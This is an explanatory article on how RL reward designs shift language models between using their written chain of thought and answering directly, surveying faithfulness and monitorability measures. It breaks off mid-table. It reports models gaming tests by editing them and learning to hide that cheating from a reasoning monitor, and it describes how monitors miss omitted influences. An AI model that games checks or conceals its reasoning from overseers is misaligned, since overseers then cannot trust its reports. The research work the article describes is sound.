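# How reward design shifts language models between their written reasoning and direct answering

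## Two routes from a question to an answer, and the rewards that act on them

A large language model is a program that continues text. Many current models respond to a question by first writing out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, and then giving an answer. Developers train models to do this because it raises accuracy on hard problems. Some developers also read the reasoning to check what a model is doing, but how much they can learn from it depends on whether the model used it to reach the answer. A model may instead go straight from the question to the answer, in which case the written reasoning doesn't affect the answer. Training influences which route a model takes. Developers train models by rewarding some responses over others, and their reward schemes differ in which part of a response they score.

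### How a model writes, and what the answer can draw on

A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then picks one and adds it to the end. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) writes the input at step *t* as the pair (*x*, *y*<sub>&lt;*t*</sub>), where *x* is the prompt and *y*<sub>&lt;*t*</sub> is all the tokens generated before that step. When the model starts its answer, its input therefore contains the question and all of the written reasoning. The answer tokens can draw on either or both, and nothing in the procedure forces them to use the reasoning.

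On some questions, models have little choice but to reason in writing. Nearly all leading models are Transformers, in which information passes up through a fixed stack of layers each time the model produces a token. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report on a recent Chinese model, describes a stack of 40. A model can't complete a calculation in a single pass if it needs more consecutive steps than the layers can perform. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that a result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it at the next step. The written reasoning therefore serves as working memory, and any long enough chain of consecutive steps has to pass through it at some point.

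A model asked for the capital of Australia can recall "Canberra" in the same step in which it writes the answer. It may first write a few sentences about how often people guess Sydney, but the answer would still be Canberra without them. By contrast, a model that works out 48,317 times 62,954 on the page writes five partial products (2,899,020,000, 96,634,000, 43,485,300, 2,415,850 and 193,268) and adds them to get 3,041,748,418. Changing one partial product changes the total too, unless the model corrects the mistake.

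Models differ in which questions they can answer without written reasoning. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) report in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* that most models get over 90% of three-digit multiplications right without working, while even frontier models can't do five-digit ones unless they write out their working. Accuracy without working varied widely on four-digit problems, with GLM-4.7 solving 31.5% and Qwen3.5-397B solving 99.3%.

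Both routes fit in a diagram with boxes for the question, the written reasoning and the answer. The reasoning route follows one arrow from the question to the written reasoning and another from the written reasoning to the answer. The direct route is a single arrow from the question to the answer. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) draws this as a causal graph and uses mediation analysis, a method from statistics, to split the effect of the question on the answer into the part that passes through the reasoning and the part that does not, with an exact formula for each.

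Both routes can contribute to the question's effect on a single answer. For example, a model might do a sum in its written reasoning and then round the result to two decimal places because the question asked for that, even though rounding never came up in the reasoning.

### Bypass, omission and concealment

Written reasoning is faithful to the extent that it reflects what produced the answer. Discussions of "unfaithful" reasoning often treat several ways of misleading the reader as one, so it helps to distinguish three outcomes.

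Bypass means that the answer comes mainly by the direct route, so changing the written reasoning barely changes the answer. The Canberra question is an everyday example. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested for bypass by planting an error in one step of a correct solution, deleting everything after it and having the model continue from there. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, a small Google model named Gemma-2-9B-IT followed the error to a wrong answer in only 3.9% of runs. On the harder puzzles of BIG-Bench Hard, it did so in 40.9%. Jia and Mu class 94.5% of the GSM8K runs as silently ignoring the error. The split between ignoring an error and openly correcting it varies greatly with the instructions given to the model that sorted the runs, but the error-following figures do not. A model that continues after a planted error can also redo the calculation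 in the new text, so the experiment shows that the altered step did not determine the answer, but not that the whole text had no effect on it.

Omission means that the written reasoning leaves out something that influenced the answer, whether or not the model used the rest of the text. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) found a clear case in medical diagnosis. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the records of thyroid patients and asked it to choose among ten conditions. Then they removed the sentence stating the patient's sex and counted how often the model still reached the correct diagnosis. By that comparison, sex had influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses. A second model read the written reasoning and almost never found that sex played a part in it.

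Bypass cannot explain this result. Bürger and colleagues counted only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without writing, so the answer depended on the written reasoning. In a further test on one of the ten conditions, they took reasoning that the model had written without the patient's sex in the record and added the sex to the question at the point where the model had settled on a diagnosis. The answer moved by about 7% of the full effect. Most of the influence must therefore have come through the written reasoning, even though that reasoning left out sex as a reason for the answer. Presumably the patient's sex changed what the model wrote about other things, but the mechanism is still unknown.

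Concealment is omission that training has rewarded by giving lower scores to text that named the influence. Suppose a model is asked to repair a program but instead edits the tests so that they pass. Models that do this often write about it openly in their reasoning; Korbak and colleagues quote an example containing the words "Let's hack". If the developer subtracts points for such remarks, the model can avoid the penalty either by no longer cheating or by no longer mentioning it. If cheating still earns points, dropping the mention keeps the most reward. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI ran a similar experiment in 2025, and according to a summary by Baherwani and colleagues, training against a monitor of the reasoning led models to hide their cheating. The word "concealment" implies no intent on the model's part. It describes a history of training, so nobody can recognise it from a single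 transcript, because the same silence about an edited test might be plain omission in one model and concealment in another.

Each outcome limits what someone checking a model can infer from its reasoning in a different way. Under bypass, a sound written argument is no evidence that the answer depends on it, and a flawed one is no evidence against the answer. Under omission, the reader can often rely on what the reasoning includes but learns little from what it leaves out. Concealment is worse because the reasoning is most likely to leave out what the reader is looking for, and a drop in suspicious remarks can mean that the training has gone wrong.

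Reading a model's written reasoning is still useful. Monitorability is how well a reader of that reasoning, usually another model, can detect a given property of the model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured it with 13 evaluations across 24 environments. In almost every setting, a monitor that saw the reasoning did substantially better than one that saw only actions and final outputs. Follow-up questions can also partly make up for what the reasoning omits. When OpenAI's researchers asked a model afterwards whether it had made real use of a hint, and let the monitor read the reasoning that followed, detection improved. But the evidence doesn't show that a model is safe whenever its reasoning looks harmless. Korbak and colleagues point out that when a model can do a task without writing out its reasoning, monitoring the text may catch some misbehaviour,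 but any harmful reasoning could have taken place inside the model's layers without appearing in the text.

Korbak and colleagues also distinguish two reasons why a model writes out its reasoning. Hard tasks require it, while on easier ones the model may write out its real considerations only out of habit. Training can change that habit without any loss of accuracy.

### Reinforcement learning and the five reward designs

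In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to the same question, a scorer gives each a number, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This repeats with new questions thousands of times. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of how it trained an early open reasoning model, describes one common version. The trainers sample 16 responses per question, subtract the group's average score from each score, and divide the result by the group's standard deviation. The resulting number sets how strongly training pushes the model toward or away from that response. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the 16 are right, the average is 0.25. Each right response then gets a push of about +1.7 and each wrong one a push of about −0.6. The push applies to the whole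 response, including the written reasoning, even when the score depends only on the answer.

Everything therefore turns on what the scorer looks at. Five designs matter for the two routes.

| Reward design | What decides the score |
|---|---|
| Answer-only grading | The final answer alone |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) | The final answer alone, as judged by an automatic checker such as a maths answer key or a test suite |
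| Preference reward | How much people, or a model trained on their choices, prefer the final response |
| Process supervision | The written steps |
| Length penalty | The number of tokens, with longer output earning less |

RLVR is one kind of answer-only grading. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes its usual rule as a positive reward for a correct answer and zero otherwise. Answer-only grading can also be done without an answer key or a test suite. In *LongTraceRL* (2026), which trains models to answer questions from long collections of documents, a language model judges whether the short final answer is correct.

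A preference reward on the final response is also computed without the written reasoning. In Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), the training code extracts the answer from the response, joins it to the question and passes only those two to the scoring model. Unlike answer-only grading for correctness, a preference reward depends on how the response comes across to a judge, so a wrong response can still score well.

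Process supervision includes more than checking the logic of each step. *LongTraceRL* adds a score for how many of the relevant names and facts the response mentions. Only correct responses can earn it, because otherwise a model could collect points by listing everything in the documents. A weight between 0 and 1 sets how much the extra score counts, and a weight of zero leaves only ordinary answer grading. A reward for keeping the reasoning in one language is also process supervision, because it is computed from the written text. Korbak and colleagues would include pressure to be brief too, but length penalties are better kept separate, since a token count doesn't depend on what the tokens mean.

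### Real training mixes the designs

Few models learn from one of these rewards alone. Among well-documented models, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of DeepSeek-R1, comes closest. DeepSeek rewarded it for correct answers in maths, coding and logic and, with equal weight, for putting its reasoning between the proper markers. The second reward depended only on the layout of the reasoning, not its content.

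The final training stage of the main DeepSeek-R1 model combined more kinds of reward. Automatic checkers graded maths, code and logic. For general requests, a preference model scored the helpfulness of the final summary only, a choice DeepSeek made to interfere less with the reasoning. A safety model scored the entire response, including the reasoning. Another reward increased with the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps because it had found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score in ways the designers did not intend.

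Later systems combine the designs even more closely. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model trained on verifiable and preference-style rewards side by side, with the length penalty built into the preference score. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports using rule-based checkers or test cases for tasks that are easy to verify, a judge model with written criteria for other tasks, and a different length penalty for each reasoning mode. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, lower effort settings carry a stronger penalty per token. DeepSeek-V4's developers also trained more than ten specialist models with their own rewards and then taught a single model to imitate them all, which makes the effect of any one reward harder to isolate.

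Several rewards shape a released model, so it is poor evidence about any one of them. If the model's written reasoning omits something that influenced its answer, the cause could be the checker, the preference score, the safety reading or the pressure to be short. Pan and colleagues add that the training algorithm, the choice of data and the way of sampling responses can also produce or mask an apparent effect of reward design. Separating these causes takes experiments that change one reward and hold the rest of the training fixed, and a way to measure how much of the answer came by each route.

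## How researchers measure which route produced an answer

Researchers can't directly observe which route produced an answer, so they infer it by changing something, such as the question or the written reasoning, and checking whether the answer changes too. Different measures change different things, so a test that detects bypass may miss omission, and some widely used scores detect neither.

### Splitting an effect into direct and indirect parts

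Suppose a model picks option C on a multiple-choice question 10% of the time, and a hint pointing to C raises that to 70%. The hint may have changed what the model wrote, and the new reasoning may then have led to C. It may also have acted on the answer directly. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, separated these possibilities using hints such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one option. They had models write their reasoning with and without the hint, then mixed the versions of the question and the reasoning and recorded the probability of the hinted answer. In the example, the four combinations might give these probabilities for C:

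| | Reasoning written without the hint | Reasoning written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Question without the hint | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Question with the hint | 0.25 | 0.70 |

In the left column, adding the hint to the question while keeping the old reasoning raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.25, so the natural direct effect is 0.15. In the top row, keeping the original question but swapping in the reasoning that the model wrote after seeing the hint raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.55, so the natural indirect effect is 0.45. The reasoning route therefore accounts for three quarters of the total effect of 0.60.

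In symbols, let *p*(*q*, *r*) be the probability of the hinted answer given question *q* and reasoning *r*, with the subscript *h* for versions with the hint and 0 for versions without it. Averaged over many questions:

- natural direct effect = *p*(*q*<sub>h</sub>, *r*<sub>0</sub>) − *p*(*q*<sub>0</sub>, *r*<sub>0</sub>)
- natural indirect effect = *p*(*q*<sub>0</sub>, *r*<sub>h</sub>) − *p*(*q*<sub>0</sub>, *r*<sub>0</sub>)
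- total effect = *p*(*q*<sub>h</sub>, *r*<sub>h</sub>) − *p*(*q*<sub>0</sub>, *r*<sub>0</sub>)

The two parts don't always sum to the total. If the bottom-right figure were 0.90, the total effect would be 0.80, but the parts would still sum to 0.60. The other 0.20 appears only when the hint is in the question and has also shaped the reasoning, perhaps because an argument for C has more effect when the question also includes a professor's opinion. The parts can also sum to more than the total. If either route alone raised the probability to 0.65 and both together raised it to 0.70, each part would be 0.55, so they would sum to 1.10, while the total effect would be 0.60.

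*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook, measures the indirect effect with the hint left in the question, as *p*(*q*<sub>h</sub>, *r*<sub>h</sub>) − *p*(*q*<sub>h</sub>, *r*<sub>0</sub>), so that the parts add up to the total. It also gives the version above as an alternative. In the example with 0.90, the indirect effect is 0.45 (56% of the total) by one definition and 0.65 (81%) by the other.

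This analysis is easier to do on language models than on people. A medical researcher can't give a patient a drug and have the patient's body respond as if it hadn't received it. Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001) explains that this is why researchers generally can't calculate the average natural direct effect from data. With a language model, the researcher only has to paste the old reasoning after the new question.

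Researchers can change the question without adding a hint. *Making Reasoning Matter* changes "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" to ask about Neptune, the Roman god of the sea, which reverses the correct answer. If the model is given the Vulcan question with the Neptune reasoning and switches from "no" to "yes", it is following the reasoning. The study counts correct answers instead of comparing probabilities.

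Mediation analysis detects bypass only for the change the researcher made. A model might do its arithmetic in the written reasoning and still take a professor's hint by the direct route. The analysis alone can't detect omission, because it doesn't involve reading the reasoning. A large indirect effect can also appear when the written reasoning didn't determine the answer. A model could settle on C as soon as it sees the hint, write a justification and finish with "so the answer is C". Pasting that text under the original question would raise the probability of C, even if the model merely copied the last line.

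### Cutting the reasoning short

Truncation can expose an answer that the model had settled on before it wrote anything. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, turned this idea into a score called Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR). They take a finished chain of *T* tokens, keep only the first *k*, and force the model to answer at that point. The probability that it now gives to its original answer is *p*<sub>k</sub>, and the probability after the full chain is *p*<sub>T</sub>. CIR is the average difference between the two over all cutting points:

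CIR = (1/*T*) × Σ JS(*p*<sub>k</sub>, *p*<sub>T</sub>), summed from *k* = 1 to *T*

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JS) measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here each distribution has only two outcomes, the original answer or something else. JS equals the entropy (uncertainty) at the midpoint of the two probabilities minus the average entropy of the two distributions. With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 bits for identical distributions to 1 bit for ones that don't overlap.

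Suppose a chain has four steps and, for simplicity, each step is one cutting point. The probability of the answer is 0.1 after each of the first three steps and 0.9 after the fourth. Probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 each have an entropy of 0.469 bits, and their midpoint of 0.5 has an entropy of 1 bit, so the divergence is 0.531 bits. The first three cutting points each contribute that amount and the last contributes nothing, so CIR is 3 × 0.531 / 4, or about 0.40 bits.

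In a chain of ten steps, the model might find the answer at step two and spend the other eight checking it. The probability is 0.1 after step one and 0.9 from then on. Only one cutting point differs from the end, so CIR is 0.531 / 10, or about 0.05 bits. Yu and colleagues class any score below 0.15 as low, yet the model needed its written reasoning as much as in the four-step case. Long checking after the answer is found can therefore look like bypass. Plotting *p*<sub>k</sub> at each cutting point distinguishes them, because the probability is high from the start under bypass but starts low and jumps when the model finds the answer and then checks it.

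In the study's data, longer reasoning was associated with higher CIR, with a correlation of 0.7 for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. This doesn't remove the problem, because the shortest chains were often ones that had collapsed. On futoshiki, a number puzzle, a Llama model's entire reasoning after training was "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from its instructions. The training also capped reasoning at 1,024 tokens, which left little room for long checks. CIR therefore detects bypass, but with false alarms of this kind, and it does not detect omission.

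Yu and colleagues pair CIR with Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), which measures whether a reader could reach the answer from the written reasoning. They delete the answer wherever it appears in the reasoning and have another model, GPT-4o-mini, work out an answer from the remaining text, once with the original question and once without it. A response scores 1 if both attempts give the same answer and 0 otherwise. For one geometry problem, a model's reasoning shrank during training to an instruction to use the formula for a triangle's orthocentre (the point where its altitudes meet), with letters in place of the coordinates, so nobody could work out the answer from it without seeing the question.

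A high SR does not rule out bypass or omission, because a model can write a complete solution that it never uses, or one that leaves out the hint that made it favour one option. A low SR does show that the text lacks something a reader needs. Yu and colleagues call the score permissive because the verifier can reach the answer even if some steps are missing. A model could also raise its score by copying the question into its reasoning, so they devised a stricter version that also removes paraphrases of the question. Using GPT-4.1-mini as the verifier made little difference, with a correlation of 0.97 between the two sets of scores.

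### Replacing the reasoning with random text

Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, tested the routes separately. To test the reasoning route, they kept the question and replaced parts of the reasoning with random content. To test whether something irrelevant could affect the answer directly, they kept the reasoning and added a misleading remark to the instruction, such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. They counted an influence as real if McNemar's test, which compares right and wrong results on the same questions, showed a change significant at the 1% level.

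They also divide each fall in accuracy by the largest possible fall, so they can compare models that started at different accuracies. With random reasoning, GPT-4's accuracy on three-digit multiplication fell from 0.816 to 0.040, about 95% of the possible fall.

The two tests sort each model and task into one of four causal structures. In a causal chain, random reasoning lowers accuracy and the misleading remark does not. In a common-cause structure only the remark does, which Fu and colleagues interpret as the model explaining an answer it already favoured. Full connection means that both lower accuracy. Isolation means that neither does, which they liken to recalling a memorised answer. Their results include an example of each, with significant falls marked by an asterisk:

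| Structure | Model and task | Normal accuracy | With random reasoning | With misleading remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal chain (type I) | GPT-4, three-digit multiplication | 0.816 | 0.040* | 0.848 |
| Common cause (type II) | GPT-4, nine-digit addition | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.826* |
| Full connection (type III) | DeepSeek-R1, nine-digit addition | 0.996 | 0.278* | 0.978* |
| Isolation (type IV) | GPT-4, school maths problems (GSM8K) | 0.946 | 0.932 | 0.946 |

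Common cause and isolation both indicate bypass. The test can't detect omission, because it doesn't examine whether the reasoning mentions what influenced the answer.

The percentages are more informative than the type labels, because the labels depend on statistical significance, which varies with the number of questions as well as the size of the effect. Fu and colleagues recorded no influence when random reasoning lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 7.1% of the possible fall on a logic test with 204 questions. They did record an influence when the misleading remark lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy by only 1.8% of the possible fall, on 500 addition problems.

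Results are also harder to interpret for models such as DeepSeek-R1, which write a long stretch of thinking, then a shorter explanation, then the answer. When Fu and colleagues randomised DeepSeek-R1's thinking but kept its explanation fixed, its multiplication accuracy barely changed, from 0.990 to 0.988. Randomising the explanation cut accuracy to 0.652. If the model had worked out the product in its thinking and repeated it in the explanation, it could still have copied the product from there after the thinking was randomised. The result therefore shows that the thinking had little direct effect on the answer, but the thinking could still have affected the answer through the explanation.

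### Checking whether a reader could spot the influence

The hint test is the most direct check for omission. Zaman and Srivastava first recorded the model's normal answer, then added a hint pointing to a randomly chosen different option. They kept only the questions on which the model switched to the hinted option. Another model then read the reasoning and judged whether it mentioned the hint. Their hints included the professor's opinion, markup that stated the answer, and a pattern of black squares beside the correct options in worked examples.

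The test detects omission but not bypass, since a model can mention a hint in its reasoning even when that reasoning had no effect on its answer. Its accuracy also depends on the judge. Zaman and Srivastava's judge matched their own labels 80% of the time, but mostly because mentions of the hint were rare. Only 36% of the mentions it flagged were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones.

A model can also switch to the hinted answer by chance. OpenAI's monitorability study accounted for this with a score called g-mean squared. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives the full formula, which multiplies the true positive rate (how often the monitor catches real influence) by the true negative rate (how often it correctly reports none). The score is named g-mean squared because this product is the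 square of the two rates' geometric mean.

In the earlier example, the hint raised the chance of C from 0.10 to 0.70. At least 0.60 / 0.70, or 86%, of the C answers given with the hint must therefore be due to it, although nobody can tell which ones. If the monitor flags 60% of all C answers given with the hint, its adjusted true positive rate, which is capped at 1, is 0.60 / 0.86, or 0.70. Suppose the monitor correctly does not flag 95% of responses without the hint and 90% of responses where the hint was present but the model chose another option. The true negative rate is the geometric mean of 0.95 and 0.90, or 0.925, so g-mean squared is 0.70 × 0.925, or about 0.65. A monitor that flags every response or none scores zero.

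Like the hint test, g-mean squared detects omission but not bypass. It is stricter in that the monitor must recognise the cue's influence, not just find a mention of it. Lewis-Lim et al. quote a model that had been told which option its colleagues favoured on a medical question. Its reasoning included "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma (C) as the adverse effect", which mentions the cue but presents it as support for a conclusion reached on clinical grounds. A check for mentions would count that sentence as disclosing the cue, but a monitor would have little reason to flag it.

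None of these scores can tell concealment from plain omission, since the difference lies in how the model was trained.

### Predicting the model's other answers

Other measures score reasoning by how well it helps an observer predict the model's behavior. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) introduced this idea as counterfactual simulatability. A person reads a model's answer and explanation for one input, then predicts the model's output on a related input. A good explanation should apply to many other inputs and lead to correct predictions about them.

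Normalized simulatability gain measures how much a model's reasoning helps to predict its other answers. A predictor, usually another language model, is given a question and the model's answer, and predicts how the model will answer a similar question, both with and without the reasoning. If its accuracy is *a*<sub>with</sub> and *a*<sub>without</sub>, the gain is (*a*<sub>with</sub> − *a*<sub>without</sub>) / (1 − *a*<sub>without</sub>), the share of the possible improvement that the reasoning provided. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), explanations from the very small model Qwen 3 0.6B raised predictors' accuracy from 65.73% to 69.51%. That is 3.78 points out of a possible 34.27, a normalized gain of 11.03%.

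Lewis-Lim and colleagues give an example in which reading a model's reasoning made predictions of its answers worse. The model judged whether two patients had diabetes, whose records differed only in genetic risk, low for one and medium for the other. It answered no for the low-risk patient, and in its reasoning it set genetic risk aside and named blood glucose as the main factor. All three predictors that read this reasoning expected another no for the second patient. The model answered yes, which the predictors without the reasoning had guessed.

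The gain can also fall for reasons unrelated to the reasoning, such as less consistent answers. If a model gives its most common answer to a question only 60% of the time, no predictor can be right more than 60% of the time. Lewis-Lim and colleagues estimate this ceiling by sampling ten answers per question. Even a perfect predictor would have reached a gain of only 64% to 73% for their untrained models, so they report changes in consistency alongside changes in the gain.

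Simulatability gain does not show whether bypass or omission occurred. Reasoning that the model never used can still describe its habits accurately, and a low gain could come from a missing factor, an inconsistent model or a question that predictors already find easy. Results also vary with the type of task. The positive results come from decisions about structured records, such as medical or employment data. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations of unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts, and found that explanations from two untrained Qwen models did not help any of five predictors.

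### Can reasoning carry a hint without naming it?

When a model changes its answer after seeing a hint but doesn't mention the hint in its written reasoning, researchers have often taken this as evidence that the reasoning was made up afterwards. In December 2025, Zaman and Srivastava reproduced the usual finding that models rarely mention the hint, which was missing from the reasoning for at least 80% of the switched answers from three small models. But Zaman and Srivastava argue that any short text must leave out some of what happened inside the model, so omitting the hint may show only that the reasoning is incomplete.

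Their best evidence comes from mediation analysis of reasoning that did not name the hint. When they placed this reasoning under the original question, the probability of the hinted answer rose. For the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero in all three small models on every dataset. Markup that stated the answer worked mostly by the direct route, while the black squares worked mostly through the reasoning. Among the larger models, Qwen-3-32B was an exception, since its reasoning lowered the probability of the hinted answer with the markup hint.

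They also looked for traces of the hint inside the models. A method called the logit lens converts a middle layer's output into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. In reasoning that never mentioned the professor, words related to the hint still appeared in the middle layers, often around "however" and at the start of numbered steps. This suggests that the hint was shaping the argument as the model wrote it, though the logit lens alone can't show that those traces affected the answer.

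Zaman and Srivastava's argument from repeated sampling is weaker. They drew 128 responses per question and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* responses would name the hint. For the professor hint, one small model reached nearly 90% at 16 responses, which they take as a sign of incomplete reporting. But this chance rises with *k* whenever the naming rate is above zero. If 10% of responses name the hint, at least one in 16 will do so about 81% of the time. They reply that unreliable honesty would produce similar growth for every type of hint, whereas the curves for markup and black squares stayed nearly flat in the small models. But a naming rate close to zero would also give a flat curve. Someone monitoring a model also usually sees only one response, so it doesn't help them that another might have named the hint.

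The mediation result shows that a model can use its written reasoning even when that reasoning omits the hint, as in the thyroid diagnoses described earlier. This is omission without bypass, so a failed hint test is poor evidence of bypass. It is still a failure for a reader who needs to know about the hint, whichever route the hint took. The size of the effect is less certain, because the judge missed most real mentions and some reasoning classified as omitting the hint may have mentioned it. A final line stating the answer could also account for part of the indirect effect.

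### When any disruption changes the answer

Researchers who truncate or replace a model's reasoning assume that the answer changes because useful content is missing. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, August 2026) showed that part of the change can come from disturbing the format. In the study, Qwen3-8B followed a group conversation and decided whether to speak. Mendi and Bent compared its decisions after full reasoning with its decisions after only the first half of the reasoning and after neutral filler of matching length.

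Cutting the reasoning in half changed 27.7% of the model's decisions, and replacing it with neutral filler changed 40.3%. Nearly all of the changed decisions were switches to speaking. This was the model's default when it answered without reasoning: it chose to speak almost every time, including in 98.9% of the cases where it should have stayed silent. Disturbing the reasoning pushed it back toward that default. A raw count of changed answers therefore can't show how heavily the model relied on what it had written, because it also includes changes caused by disrupting how the model normally works.

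To isolate the effect of the reasoning's content, Mendi and Bent subtract the rate at which filler preserved the model's original decisions from the rate at which half of the real reasoning did. The difference was 12.6 percentage points, a modest but statistically clear effect. It probably understates how much the content matters, because the half they kept may have stopped before the part that settled the decision. When they tried to predict the final decision from the model's internal activity three quarters of the way through the reasoning, they did little better than from the conversation's text alone, but by the end they could predict it almost perfectly.

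The same doubt applies to Fu and colleagues' random text, to the three dots that Zaman and Srivastava used in place of reasoning in another of their tests, and to CIR, which forces the model to answer partway through its reasoning. A large effect from any of these is more convincing with a filler comparison. Mendi and Bent learned this when a training reward they built on the raw truncation result failed to make their model rely more on the content of its reasoning.

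When a model makes confident yes-or-no decisions, scores based on how much each reasoning step raises the answer's probability come out near zero, even for reasoning that matters. Mendi and Bent found that their model gave its chosen action a probability close to 1 whether the reasoning was intact, corrupted or absent.

Results also vary between training runs. Mendi and Bent trained the model three times with the same accuracy reward, changing only the random seed, and the filler-adjusted effect was +4.6, −7.0 and +11.0 percentage points. If researchers train only one model with each of two reward designs, a gap of that size is weak evidence that the designs differ in effect.

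## What each reward reinforces in theory

A reward affects a model only through the rule that turns scores into changes in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. From that rule, we can work out which parts of a response each reward design can reinforce or discourage, and why rewarding right answers may or may not lead a model to rely on its reasoning.

### How a score reaches the reasoning and the answer

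Let *q* be the question, *t* the written reasoning, *y* the answer and *R* the reward. The model writes the reasoning with probability *p*(*t* | *q*) and then the answer with probability *p*(*y* | *q*, *t*), so the whole response has a probability equal to the product of the two. Training tries to raise *J*, the average reward over all the responses the model might give:

*J* = Σ *p*(*t* | *q*) × *p*(*y* | *q*, *t*) × *R*, summed over all *t* and *y*

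The gradient ∇*J* is the change in the weights that raises *J* fastest. Nobody can sum over every possible response, but the gradient of any probability *p* equals *p* × ∇log *p*, and this turns the sum into an average that trainers can estimate from samples. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the response splits into a reasoning term and an answer term. Trainers also subtract a baseline *b*, such as the average score for the question. Probabilities always sum to 1, which makes the ∇log *p* terms average to zero, so a baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled response reduces noise without changing the average gradient. The result is the policy gradient:

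∇*J* = average of (*R* − *b*) × [∇log *p*(*t* | *q*) + ∇log *p*(*y* | *q*, *t*)]

Under answer-only grading, *R* depends only on the question and the answer, but (*R* − *b*) multiplies both terms, so the update reaches the reasoning tokens too. Pan and colleagues describe this kind of reward as zero at every token except the last, which makes it hard to tell which tokens deserve credit. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about steps, since the reward doesn't show which step caused the success or failure.

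On average, though, the reasoning term favours some texts over others. Let *V*(*t*) be the average reward of the answers the model gives after writing *t*. Averaged over those answers, the reasoning term becomes (*V*(*t*) − *b*) × ∇log *p*(*t* | *q*). Training therefore makes a piece of reasoning more common, regardless of its content, if right answers follow it more often than usual.

If the model ignores its reasoning completely, *V*(*t*) is the same for every text, and the reasoning term averages to zero. In any one batch, the right answers will happen to follow certain wordings, and training will make those wordings slightly more likely, but these changes have no consistent direction over many batches. Answer-only grading therefore puts no steady pressure on unused reasoning to become useful or to disappear.

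The answer term raises the probability of correct answers given everything in the model's input. The model gets the same reward whether it improves by making better use of the reasoning or of the question.

### A toy model of the pull toward reasoning

A toy model with invented numbers makes the trade-off concrete. It is purely an illustration and comes from no published study. Suppose the answer follows the written reasoning with probability *L*, and is then right 90% of the time. Otherwise the answer comes by the direct route and is right 40% of the time. With 1 point for a right answer, the average reward is:

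0.90 × *L* + 0.40 × (1 − *L*) = 0.40 + 0.50 × *L*

The reward rises by 0.50 as *L* goes from 0 to 1. This increase is the pull toward reasoning, and it equals the gap between the two accuracies. On tasks that a model can solve only by writing out its reasoning, the gap stays wide. On other tasks, training can also improve direct accuracy. If it rises to 0.85, the pull shrinks to 0.05, even though the reasoning is as accurate as before.

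If a penalty of 0.10 applies only to written reasoning, the reasoning route earns 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 and the direct route earns 0.85. The pull toward reasoning is then −0.05, so training favours the direct route even though the reasoning route still gives more right answers.

The size of the gap also affects how quickly a model changes. If trainers keep only the correct responses and train the model to imitate them, each round multiplies the odds of the reasoning route by the ratio of the two accuracies. With an accuracy of 0.90 for reasoning and 0.40 for direct answering, the ratio is 2.25, and *L* climbs from 0.10 to above 0.90 in six rounds. The same climb takes 77 rounds if direct answering has an accuracy of 0.85, because the ratio is then only 1.06.

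In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) proved a result of this form for parity, the task of saying whether a string contains an odd or even number of a given symbol. Some of their training examples worked through the string step by step, and the rest gave only the answer. The models learned to write long solutions about as often as they had seen them. The long solutions were correct, while the short answers were guesses that were correct half the time. Keeping only correct responses therefore doubles the odds of a long solution each round. A model that starts at 5% long solutions passes one third after four rounds, and above one third its most likely output is the long solution.

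The proof covers a simplified linear model and a checker that evaluates the whole solution. In experiments with Transformers, Tsilivis and colleagues found the same growth in response length and accuracy when they rewarded only the final answer. But the short responses in these experiments contained no reasoning, so the result is about whether a model writes out its reasoning and does not show whether the model uses it.

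The system in *Thinkless* (Fang, Ma and Wang, 2025) closely resembles the toy model with a writing cost. The first token of each response commits the model to either long reasoning or a short answer. A correct short answer earns 1, a correct answer after long reasoning earns 1 − γ, with γ between 0 and 1, and a wrong answer earns −1 in either mode. If long reasoning is correct with probability *a* and a short answer with probability *d*, long reasoning earns more on average when 2(*a* − *d*) is greater than γ*a*. A larger accuracy gap should therefore lead to more reasoning.

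Their results on four maths tests follow that order. The table lists long-reasoning accuracy for the model before this training and short-answer accuracy for the model that supplied the short examples.

| Test | Long-reasoning accuracy | Short-answer accuracy | Gap in points | Questions on which the trained model chose long reasoning |
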